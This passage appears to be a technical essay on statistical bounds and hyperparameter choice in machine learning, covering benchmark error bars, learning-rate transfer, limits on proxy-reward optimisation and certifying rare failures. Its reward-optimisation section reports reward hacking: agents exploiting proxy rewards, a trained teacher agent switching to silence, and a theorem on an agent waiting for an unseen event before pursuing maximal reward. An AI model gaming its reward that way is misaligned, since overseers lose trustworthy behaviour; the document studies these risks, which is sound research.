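The same inequalities can put error bars on a benchmark score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the standard normal interval (the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept this for benchmarks with thousands of questions but object to it for small ones. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right, the normal interval has zero width.

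They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval calculates the standard error from each possible true score instead of estimating it from the data. The table compares two-sided 95% intervals for 100 independent questions. Coverage is the probability that the interval contains the true error rate.

| Interval | Coverage if true error is 10% | Coverage if true error is 2% | Interval after 10 errors |
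|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0 to 0.236 |
| Normal | 93.2% | 86.6% | 0.041 to 0.159 |
| Wilson | 93.6% | 94.9% | 0.055 to 0.174 |
| Exact binomial | 95.6% | 98.5% | 0.049 to 0.176 |

Hoeffding's interval is valid, but in large samples it needs more than five times as many questions as the normal interval to reach the same width at an error rate of 10%. At 1% it needs nearly 50 times as many, so it is poorly suited to showing that failures are very rare. It remains useful for scores that can take any value between 0 and 1, where the binomial calculation doesn't apply.

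Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact binomial interval too wide, while *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes its extra width as a modest drawback. With 10 errors in 100, the exact interval is about 7% wider than Wilson's. That seems acceptable when a release decision depends on the guarantee, and Wilson's interval is fine for routine reporting.

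Wilson intervals also did better than the usual methods in newer tests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulated yes/no evaluations with 15 to 100 items. Wilson intervals had 95.3% coverage, compared with 83.7% for the t-interval (a small-sample version of the normal interval) and 82.5% for the bootstrap, which resamples the data. On real evaluation data, the Wilson intervals were more reliable than the t-intervals and slightly narrower on average.

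One can also get more data by sampling several answers to each question. If questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, Miller calculates that averaging two answers per question cuts the variance of the score by a third. More repeats can cut it by at most two thirds, because the remaining third comes from which questions are on the test. That part disappears if one only wants the model's success rate on those particular questions. For this aim, *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) gives intervals that were narrower than both Hoeffding and exact binomial ones in all 135 settings compared, often by about half or more.

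Miller advises comparing two models by taking the difference between their scores on each question, as in the paired race above. If the scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the estimated difference without requiring more data.

Dependence between questions can matter more than the choice of interval. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to get several questions wrong. Miller found that accounting for this dependence raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, which makes the 95% margin about 2.6 points. Hoeffding's inequality, applied as if all the questions were independent, gives a margin of 1.4 points, so even the worst-case interval is too narrow here.

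## Checking a recommended setting before using it

A few small experiments can often show whether a setting recommended by a proof will work, which the proof itself rarely shows. The check takes seven steps.

1. Ask whether the advice relies on the bound as a guarantee, a ranking, a value or a scaling rule.
2. Put your own numbers into the bound. This takes minutes and sometimes settles the matter, as it did for sharpness-aware minimization, where the bound gave no usable radius.
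3. List the assumptions and mark those that an experiment can measure, such as the variance of rewards or the length of the gradients.
4. Train with three to five settings and compare the bound with the measured result at each. The slack can be large, but it should be roughly constant.
5. In a small run, multiply the recommended value by ¼, ½, 1, 2 and 4. If the best result is at either end, extend the range.
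6. Repeat the sweep at a second scale, for example with four times as many steps. A single scale can test a value but not a scaling rule.
7. Compare the recommended setting with its strongest rival on held-out data that played no part in the earlier steps. The data should match the intended use, since Nakai and colleagues found that measures that rank models well on ordinary images may not do so on corrupted ones.

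Steps 4 and 5 can usually share the same runs. Repeating one setting with several random seeds also helps, because it shows how large a difference between settings has to be to stand out from random variation. If the advice relies on a guarantee, experiments can expose a false assumption, but they can't show that the bound holds in cases nobody tried.

### An illustration

This example uses invented numbers. A team plans to train a classifier for harmful messages for 640,000 steps, with plain SGD and linear decay, using each message once. A colleague recommends a base learning rate of 0.025. In a pilot run of 2,500 steps, the weights ended up a distance D = 10 from where they started, and the gradients had a typical length of G = 0.5. With these values, the formula D/(G√T), where T is the number of steps, gives a learning rate of 0.4 for the pilot run and 0.025 for the full run.

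The advice gives a value for the learning rate and a scaling rule, under which the best rate falls as 1/√T. The bound on the excess loss is D²/(γT) + G²γ, which is a low 0.0125 for the full run, but the team can't rely on it because it holds only for convex losses. The team can, however, measure whether D and G stay the same in longer runs.

| Base rate | Bound, 2,500 steps | Measured loss, 2,500 steps | Bound, 10,000 steps | Measured loss, 10,000 steps |
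|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.425 | 0.55 | 0.125 | 0.380 |
| 0.2 | 0.250 | 0.42 | 0.100 | 0.325 |
| 0.4 | 0.200 | 0.36 | 0.125 | 0.325 |
| 0.8 | 0.250 | 0.38 | 0.213 | 0.390 |
| 1.6 | 0.425 | 0.55 | – | – |

The team can't calculate the slack because it doesn't know the lowest possible loss, but it can check whether the slack is even by comparing how the bound and the measured loss change from row to row. At 2,500 steps, the bound falls by 0.225 between rates of 0.1 and 0.4, and the measured loss falls by 0.19. Between 0.4 and 1.6, each rises by as much as it fell. The slack is nearly even, and the recommended rate of 0.4 is the best of the five.

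At 10,000 steps, the rule gives a rate of 0.2, but 0.2 and 0.4 do equally well, so the best rate is probably about 0.28. A larger D may explain the difference. G hasn't changed, but the weights now end up 14 from where they started instead of 10, and with D = 14 the formula gives 0.28. The slack between the bound and the loss also grows with the rate now. Between rates of 0.1 and 0.8, the bound rises by almost 0.09 and the loss by only 0.01.

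Making the run four times as long therefore lowered the best rate by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2. If this trend continues, the best rate for the full run is about 0.1, four times the recommended value. The team tests the trend against the 1/√T rule by training for 40,000 steps at two rates. For a run of that length, the rule gives a best rate of 0.1 and the trend gives 0.2. The loss on fresh messages is 0.335 at 0.1 and 0.310 at 0.2, and runs that differ only in random seed differ by about 0.003, so the team rejects the rule and the rate of 0.025 derived from it. It would have kept the rule if 0.1 had given the lower loss. Not counting repeats, these tests take about a fifth as many steps as the full run.

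Real training can depart from the 1/√T rule in the same direction. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula for the best constant learning rate of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The rate was inversely proportional to the number of training tokens raised to the power 0.35. Quadrupling the data therefore multiplies the rate by about 0.6 under their formula, compared with 0.5 under the 1/√T rule.

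### When tuning on held-out data goes wrong

Choosing the setting with the best held-out score can also fail, because that setting may have scored best by luck. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalyses seven published collections of tuning runs to measure how often this does harm.

Relative overtuning measures the final choice against the configurations that led earlier in the search. Suppose the first configuration has an error of 20% on new data, a later leader has 15%, and the final choice has a better held-out score but an error of 21%. The final choice is 6 points worse than the later leader, which was 5 points better than the first configuration, so the relative overtuning is 6/5, or 1.2. Any value above 1 means that the final choice does worse on new data than the first configuration.

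About 60% of runs had no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of the possible gain. But about 10% ended with a configuration that was worse on new data than the default or the first one tried. These shares exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning could have improved the score by less than 0.001. When the possible gain is small, losing more than all of it may still add little error. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than 15% of runs ended worse than they began.

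Schneider and colleagues looked for causes of overtuning in one collection that varied the conditions systematically. Overtuning was more likely with small datasets, a single held-out split and flexible models. Using 5,000 examples instead of 500 cut the odds of overtuning by almost half. Five rounds of five-fold cross-validation cut them by 38% compared with a single split. The odds were five times as high for CatBoost, a program for boosted trees, as for a regularised linear model. Scoring by log loss instead of accuracy made overtuning slightly more common but more than halved its typical size. Overtuning was also slightly more common with Bayesian optimisation than with random search, but about a quarter smaller. Stopping the search early helped only a little.

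Another remedy is to draw a new random split for each configuration. A single fixed split can happen to make all the good configurations look poor at once, which is less likely when each has its own split. Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, found that this often made a single split about as good as five-fold cross-validation, which takes more computation. In the reanalysis by Schneider and colleagues, however, reshuffling slightly increased overtuning overall, though it clearly reduced it for single splits scored by how well the model ranked positive examples above negative ones.

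Nagler and colleagues also prove a bound on the extra error from choosing the wrong configuration. With four hyperparameters and a standard deviation of 0.02 in the held-out error, the bound for fixed splits is at least 2.24, which is too large to be informative. They accept that its constants have little practical relevance and use the bound only to predict that new splits should help when many configurations are almost equally good and their held-out errors are not strongly correlated. Their simulations confirmed this.

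Reusing held-out data does less harm in some settings. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 image and text classifiers to compare two ways of choosing among 30 configurations, by validation accuracy and by test accuracy. Choosing by test accuracy inflated the scores, but often by little compared with the variation between data splits. The ranking of models hardly changed as long as every model was treated the same way. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) also reports little overfitting to the validation data in its searches.

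Fregonara and colleagues warn that it is unfair to compare a model tuned on the test set with one tuned on other data. The same problem arises when comparing a theoretically recommended setting with the best setting from a sweep, so the last step of the procedure needs fresh data.

More data can't help if the held-out score measures the wrong thing. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) tuned the learning rate and one other setting of DPO for five sizes of the language model Qwen3. They scored each choice on chat benchmarks, with 0 for the best configuration and 1 for the worst. Choosing the configuration with the lowest validation loss gave an average score of 0.62, and for the smallest model it selected the worst configuration. They recommend choosing by several benchmarks that match the intended use.

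### Carrying a learning rate to a wider model

Some theoretical advice doesn't come from a worst case. The best-known example for large models is the maximal update parameterization, or μP, which Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived by studying networks as their width goes to infinity. It is designed to keep the changes in each layer's output the same size at every width, so that developers can tune the learning rate on a narrow model and reuse it on a wide one.

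Each hidden unit adds up signals from all n units in the layer before it. Adam changes every weight by roughly the learning rate, so if all n changes move the sum in the same direction, the sum changes n times as much as it would from one change. μP therefore divides the learning rate of the hidden layers by the width n. The embedding layer only looks up a stored vector for each token, so its learning rate stays the same.

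The rule often works well across widths. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) compares μP with a standard setup on three architectures. In the standard setup, the wider model's best learning rate was a third of the narrow model's, and reusing the narrow model's rate raised the loss by 1.1% to 8.7%. With μP, reusing the narrow model's rate gave a slightly lower loss than the standard setup reached even after its rate was retuned.

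The derivation assumes that weight updates line up closely with a layer's inputs at every width. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) measured this alignment in Llama-style models and found that the assumption held only briefly at the start of training. After that, a given percentage change in the weights had about the same effect at every width, so wide models needed percentage changes as large as narrow ones did.

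Later in training, these changes are proportional to the square root of the product of the learning rate and the weight decay. If a model is 16 times as wide and μP divides its learning rate by 16, the changes fall to a quarter of their size. Multiplying the weight decay by 16 as well keeps them constant, and the learning rate transferred well with this correction but poorly without it. μP's remaining effect is to make updates smaller early in training, which acts as an extra warmup. Kosson and colleagues could largely reproduce this benefit with an added exponential warmup, but not with a longer linear one.

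Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, instead attribute nearly all of μP's advantage to the higher learning rate of the embedding layer. They tested all 16 combinations of the four differences between μP and the standard setup. Some of their models transferred well even without weight decay. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because Kosson and colleagues note that weights without decay keep growing until their percentage changes no longer depend on the learning rate.

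If μP works for reasons other than those in its derivation, the derivation is a poor guide to when it will fail. Kalra and Barkeshli found that when training data grew in proportion to model size, weight decay made wide models less tolerant of errors in the predicted learning rate. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) reports that μP transferred well to wider image classifiers but not to a much deeper one. The theory covers only width, and that test also reused the learning rate on a new dataset, which μP's designers had warned might not work.

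At larger scale, Zhou and colleagues compared their fitted formula with μP, which they had extended to cover depth, weight decay and the length of training. They trained models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, and the formula did better at both sizes. After a final stage of training, the smaller model scored 43.5% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with the formula's settings and 42.2% with μP's. Giving the embedding layer its own learning rate brought no real gain, unlike in Kalra and Barkeshli's experiments. Zhou and colleagues suggest that newer architectures are stable enough without it.

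The sweep at a second scale directly tests μP and can use very small models. *Block-Based Double Decoders* (2026) trained models on a full grid of learning rates and widths, starting at 0.5 million parameters and using two random seeds, and checked that the best learning rate stayed the same across widths.

Configurations can rank similarly on two small models and still rank differently on a larger one. In the DPO experiments, the chat rankings of nine shared configurations were similar for the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models, and also similar among the models with 4 to 14 billion, but the order tended to reverse between the two groups. Mahadik and colleagues also tried choosing a configuration from partial runs of the target model, scored on all their benchmarks together. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the scores after about 30% of training identified the best configuration, whereas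 the one chosen using the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst of the nine. Partial runs were less reliable for the largest model, where the correlation between early and final rankings was 0.63, compared with 0.85 for the 4-billion-parameter model.

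## Limiting how hard a proxy reward is optimised

Developers often train a language model to score highly under a reward model, a network that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. The score is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Reward models are most accurate on responses like those in their training data, so a language model that moves far from its base policy (its behaviour before this training) to score higher tends to produce responses that the reward model overrates. Several hyperparameters limit how far the language model can move, and some of them come with a worst-case bound on harm.

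### Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer for goals that leave out something people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the AI safety institute where she worked, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the actions the base policy might take by their proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q by probability, and samples from that part of the base policy. With q = 1, it behaves like the base policy. As q approaches 0, it picks the available action with the highest proxy reward.

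Let D(a) be the probability that the base policy takes action a, Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does, and h(a) the harm from a, which is never negative. The proof of the bound takes two lines:

1. The quantilizer either discards an action or makes it at most 1/q times as likely, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.
2. Summing over all actions, expected harm = Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)h(a).

If the base policy causes a disaster once in a million actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in ten thousand, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

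Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the base policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. It can return a response a only if at least one draw produced it, and the probability of that is at most nD(a) by the union bound. Expected harm is therefore at most n times the base level, so n = 100 has the same bound as q = 0.01.

We can also calculate how far best-of-n moves from the base policy in KL divergence. Rank all base responses by proxy reward on a scale from 0 to 1. A single draw has a uniformly distributed rank u, while the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of ln(n·u^(n−1)) under that density, which is

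ln n − (n−1)/n.

This is exact if no two responses tie, and an upper limit otherwise. It is 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

The harm bound covers only one selection. If a model quantilizes each step of a plan separately, the probability of a harmful sequence can grow by a factor of 1/q at every step. With q = 0.01, it can grow by a factor of a million over three steps, so a one-in-a-million disaster could become certain. The model has to select among whole plans to keep the guarantee.

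### Does the bound say which q to use?

A developer who knows the base rate of harm and the highest acceptable rate can divide the first by the second to get q. But measuring a base rate of one in a million takes millions of samples and a reliable test for harm in each one. A developer with such a test could also use it to add a harm penalty to the proxy reward.

The bound can also be used to weigh harm against performance. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, treats true performance as the proxy reward plus an unmeasured part. If the unmeasured part is never positive and costs the base policy at most k on average, then

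true performance ≥ average proxy reward of the quantilizer − k/q.

Suppose proxy rewards under the base policy follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The right-hand side is then largest at q = 0.026 for k = 0.01 and at about q = 0.0004 for k = 0.0001. The recommended q therefore changes by a factor of more than 60 depending on k, which the proxy reward leaves out.

The gap between the bound and the actual harm also varies. Harm reaches the bound only if all the harmful actions are in the top fraction q. If harm is unrelated to the proxy reward, it stays at the base level for every q, so the gap widens as q falls.

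Carey shows that the right strategy depends on how the proxy can be wrong. If the unmeasured part of the reward has an upper limit but no lower limit, a quantilizer has the best guarantee. If it has a lower limit but no upper limit, the best guarantee comes from either full optimisation or imitation of the base policy. If it has neither limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

His experiments used human demonstrations of three simulated tasks. In Mountain Car, the proxy rewarded being far to the right instead of reaching the finish quickly. In Hopper, it rewarded leaning forward instead of moving forward without falling. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game score, which did not penalise trapping the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely. Agents trained to maximise the proxy exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better than them.

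However, quantilizers rarely beat plain imitation. With q = 0.01, they did much better in Hopper but somewhat worse in the other two tasks. The guarantee applied only in Pinball, where the dataset had 380 games, so the top 1% is about four games, which is very little to learn from. The theorem also assumes that the quantilizer can sample exactly from the base policy, but Carey's quantilizers had to learn that policy from demonstrations.

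### Measured over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as optimisation increases. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard and trained smaller proxies on its preferences. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, the gold reward followed

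- d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and
- d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Both curves rise and then fall, with peaks at d = α/(2β) and d = e^(α/β − 1), so someone who has measured α and β can calculate the best amount of optimisation. The best-of-n curve, fitted on n up to 1,000, correctly predicted results up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

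The KL divergence at which the gold reward peaks doesn't carry over from one method to another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. In their experiments, a KL penalty acted like early stopping, because the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. They warn that this result may be sensitive to other hyperparameters. If it holds, a developer can save checkpoints during training and choose among them using fresh human ratings, without tuning the penalty.

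In practice, developers set the limit by trial. They either fix a coefficient β that multiplies the KL divergence, or adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target. Some have dropped the limit. DAPO, a 2025 training recipe for reasoning models, has no KL penalty because such models have to diverge far from the initial model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how a KL budget should grow with the amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. A policy with a budget of K nats can then raise the average true reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. This has the same shape as the bound for η in the first section, and minimising it gives σ√(2K). A similar argument covers the M comparisons that the reward model learned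 from. Together they give

gain ≤ σ √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget doesn't raise the limit, so the budget should grow with the logarithm of M. A thousand times as much data adds only 6.9 nats.

The rule did well when Aouad and colleagues tested it with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the true reward and fitted better than formulas in which the gain grows linearly or as the square root of M.

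The theorem doesn't determine the budget. With 300,000 comparisons, ln(pM) is 12.6 nats if p = 1 and 5.7 nats if p = 0.001, and p is a simplification that nobody can measure directly. The matching lower bound levels off at a smaller budget, about half as large when p = 1. The theorem also describes gains that level off, while the gains Gao and colleagues measured eventually turned into losses, so it can't be used to estimate how much harm an excessive budget would do.

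### Why a KL limit is a weak guarantee

A KL limit bounds the probability of rare disasters much less tightly than the factor n does. Best-of-16 makes no response more than 16 times as likely, and its KL divergence is 1.84 nats. Another policy with the same KL divergence could make a rare disaster far more likely. The table shows how likely a one-in-a-million harm could become under three limits, each set to the value that best-of-16 reaches. The χ² divergence is the average, under the base policy, of (ratio − 1)², where the ratio is a response's new probability divided by its old one.

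| Quantity limited | Value for best-of-16 | Highest possible probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio | 16 | 0.0016% |
| χ² divergence | 7.26 | 0.27% |
| KL divergence | 1.84 nats | 16.5% |

KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between an action's probability under the policy and under the reference policy, so a policy can make a few rare actions many times more likely while increasing the divergence only a little.

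Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence from the base policy arbitrarily close to zero. "Heavy-tailed" means that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

For example, suppose rewards above t have probability 1/t³, so rewards above 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to one in a thousand adds about 1.5 to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of 0.013 nats from the original distribution. Raising the probability of rewards above a million to one in a million adds the same amount to the average, but the divergence is only 0.00003 nats. With a light tail, where rewards above t have probability e^(−t), each of these changes would produce a divergence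 of about 1 nat.

The theorem assumes that the reward has a finite mean and depends only on the finished text, which suits language models. If true utility is light-tailed, a policy this close to the base policy has almost the same utility, so the extra reward is almost all error. But the theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training might not find them.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and utility are light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes true utility grow without limit. The two reward models they tested looked light-tailed. They also searched for text with unusually high rewards, but the base policy was so unlikely to write the highest-reward example that using it in 1% of responses would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and add less than 0.03 to the average reward. Over-optimisation happens anyway,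 which they attribute to error and utility not being independent. If they are right, this reassuring theorem doesn't apply to real reward models either.

Clipping the reward at a maximum removes the heavy tail, but it hides real differences in tasks such as trading, where extreme gains and losses matter. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose using many proxies, each with a threshold beyond which further improvement adds no reward, and testing the model on proxies held out of training.

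### When the base policy is an imitation

All of these limits are relative to the base policy, which is a learned imitation of people. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of one in a thousand because it has too little data to rule it out. A policy identical to the imitator has zero KL divergence from it, even though its KL divergence from people is infinite. The quantilizer bound has the same weakness, because it multiplies the imitator's rate of harm by 1/q.

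Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that this problem can persist however much data the imitator has. Their imitator is an ideal Bayesian that assigns weight to every computable explanation of people's behaviour, with more weight on shorter programs. Each explanation has a variant that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened, and then predicts reward-maximising behaviour. If the change takes Δ extra bits to describe, the variant has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original, and past data can't distinguish the two. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then pursue nearly the highest possible reward, while adding only about Δ bits of KL divergence in total over the rest of its life.

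More data uses up some of the simple events, so Δ does increase, but extremely slowly. The theorem assumes that the reward and the new event are both simple to describe, and that the agent can find near-optimal plans. It also assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator, which no real model is. Concluding that the theorem's result is dangerous requires the further assumption that nearly maximal reward requires bad behaviour.

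Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher, with the language model Mixtral as both the base policy and the student. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. With a KL budget of 20 nats for a 256-token conversation, or 0.08 nats per token, the agent learned to say nothing. The student said nothing either, which counted as neutral. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, since silence is easy to predict once it has become a pattern. Another language model preferred the base policy's teaching in 89% of comparisons. With a budget of 10 nats, it did so in 85%, after the researchers excluded one of four runs because it had learned too little.

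This confirms that an agent can use a small budget to switch to a simple behaviour that people would rarely show, but it doesn't test whether nearly optimal policies are simple in general. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the agent was silent at least as often, although the KL divergence per token was lower. A per-token limit can therefore look strict while allowing a complete change of behaviour. Cohen and colleagues also tried the usual constant penalty, but the agent either ignored it after finding a good strategy or never learned one.

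One proposal is a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible explanation of people's behaviour gives it. If the true explanation is among these, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the people it imitates. The probabilities add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator. The threshold for "sufficiently plausible" is also a hyperparameter, and the value that the proof requires depends on the prior weight of the unknown true explanation.

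### Penalties derived from bounds

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive a value of n from a bound. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on responses from the base policy. Applying the factor n to the squared error shows that the mean squared error on selected responses is at most nε², so the typical error is at most ε√n. Too small an n has a cost as well, because the draws may not include a good response. For rewards between 0 and 1, leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

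shortfall from a good policy ≤ C/n + ε√n.

C measures how much more likely the good policy makes its responses than the base policy does. The n derived from the bound is of order (C/ε)^(2/3). With C = 10 and ε = 0.1, n is about 22 and the bound is 0.93, which is almost vacuous. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises n to 100 and lowers the bound to 0.2. The dependence on ε is useful because it shows that n should be larger when the reward model is better. But C and ε differ from prompt to prompt, and a developer rarely knows either.

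Huang and colleagues also prove that, in general, no choice of n gives best-of-n the best possible guarantee. Their alternative maximises the proxy reward minus β times a χ² penalty, and it achieves the best possible guarantee, up to a constant, when β is of order ε/√C. This choice of β still depends on the unknown ε and C, but n no longer controls the amount of optimisation, so the developer can make n as large as the available compute allows.

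Huang and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and science questions with 8,192 samples per question. With the weakest reward model, it raised the accuracy of the language model Phi-3-Mini on school mathematics by 0.9%, while best-of-n lowered it by 5.6%. With the two largest reward models, best-of-n did about as well as the new method or slightly better on the same test. Many of the other differences were within the margin of error. The comparison favoured the new method, because they chose the best β but did not tune n for best-of-n.

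Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their base averages. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1−r²) times an error term that has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward. Moving to a new policy can shift the average error by at most √χ², by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Therefore

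true gain ≥ ( proxy gain − √( (1−r²)χ² ) ) / r.

Maximising the right-hand side means penalising √χ² with a coefficient of σ√(1−r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward. A developer can estimate r by having people rate a sample of base responses, so this recommendation is easier to apply than most in this section.

However, the bound is looser in some cases than in others. The table gives the bound for best-of-n with r = 0.9 and normally distributed proxy rewards. The last column shows the actual gain if the true reward and the proxy are jointly normal.

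| n | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.71 | 1.28 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.66 | 1.59 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.41 | 1.86 |
| 64 | 2.34 | −0.10 | 2.11 |

The bound favours n = 8, although more samples always help in the jointly normal case, because it must also cover cases where errors are concentrated among the responses that best-of-n selects. A correlation measured on the base policy can't rule those cases out.

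The theory also implies that the penalty should be on changes in how often the policy reaches each situation, instead of changes in its actions. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one response but differ for agents that act repeatedly. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step took actions close to the base policy's but pushed patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

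Laidlaw and colleagues found that this advice worked. On the insulin task, the true reward (in thousands) was −47.6 with the best χ² penalty on situations and actions together, −73.4 with the best KL penalty on actions alone, −72.6 for the base policy and −599 with no penalty. Penalties on situations also did best in the three other tasks with repeated actions. For a language model, the true reward was 16.94 with χ² and 16.81 with KL, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The base policy reached 16.37, and training with no penalty reached 9.16.

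These results support the type of penalty more than the formula for its coefficient. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of coefficients for each penalty and reported the one with the highest true reward. A developer who has only a proxy can't select a coefficient this way. For the language model, the range went down to 0.0001σ, a value the formula would give only for an almost perfect proxy.

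## Bounding how often a deployed model fails

Before releasing a model, a developer may want to claim that it takes a harmful action in fewer than one task in a million. Here the hyperparameter is the number of tests, and a worst-case bound determines how many are enough to support the claim. Most reasonable confidence intervals give similar answers in ordinary evaluations, where models make many mistakes. The choice of bound matters far more when failures are rare, because the best result a developer can hope for is usually no failures.

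### How many clean tests are enough

If each test fails independently with probability p, the probability that all n tests pass is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This probability falls to 5% when p is ln 20/n, or about 3/n. A developer who sees no failures can therefore state with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n, a bound known as the rule of three.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid limit for the same data, and so does the empirical Bernstein bound used in racing.

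| Bound | 95% limit after 3,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed for one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial (rule of three) | 0.10% | 3.0 million |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.29% | 8.6 million |
| Hoeffding | 2.2% | 1.5 trillion |

To certify a failure rate of at most p, Hoeffding's inequality requires 1/(2p) times as many tests as the exact rule. The excess again comes from allowing for the largest possible variance. For a rate of one in a million, the ratio is 500,000. At 1,000 tests per second, the exact rule takes 50 minutes and Hoeffding's inequality takes 47 years, so someone who used Hoeffding's would wrongly conclude that testing the claim is impossible.

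To pass reliably, a model needs a failure rate far below the target. If its true rate is one in two million, it gets through 3 million tests without a failure only 22% of the time. For a 95% chance of passing, the true rate must be about one in 58 million. The developer can plan a longer test that tolerates some failures, such as one in 4.7 million tests or two in 6.3 million. But, as in racing, the developer has to choose the length in advance or correct for repeated checks.

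### What testing alone can't certify

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system that is allowed to fail with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

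Language models are easier to test in this respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and many tasks take only seconds. Butler and Finelli allowed for such cases. If a system receives one input an hour but each test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.1 million years shrink to 32. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, but say that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test oracle, the procedure that decides whether an output is a failure, can be trusted. If the oracle misses half of all failures, 3 million clean tests support a limit of two failures per million instead of one, and if nobody knows how many it misses, they support no limit.

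Their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asks how long a system that has worked so far will keep working. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, the probability that a system lasts another s hours after t hours without failure is

t / (t + s).

The system therefore has even odds of surviving another period as long as the test. A 95% chance of surviving a given period requires a test 19 times as long as that period. A shorter test is enough only for someone who already had good reason to trust the system. In one example, an observer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants even odds of surviving a million hours must essentially have believed in those odds before the test.

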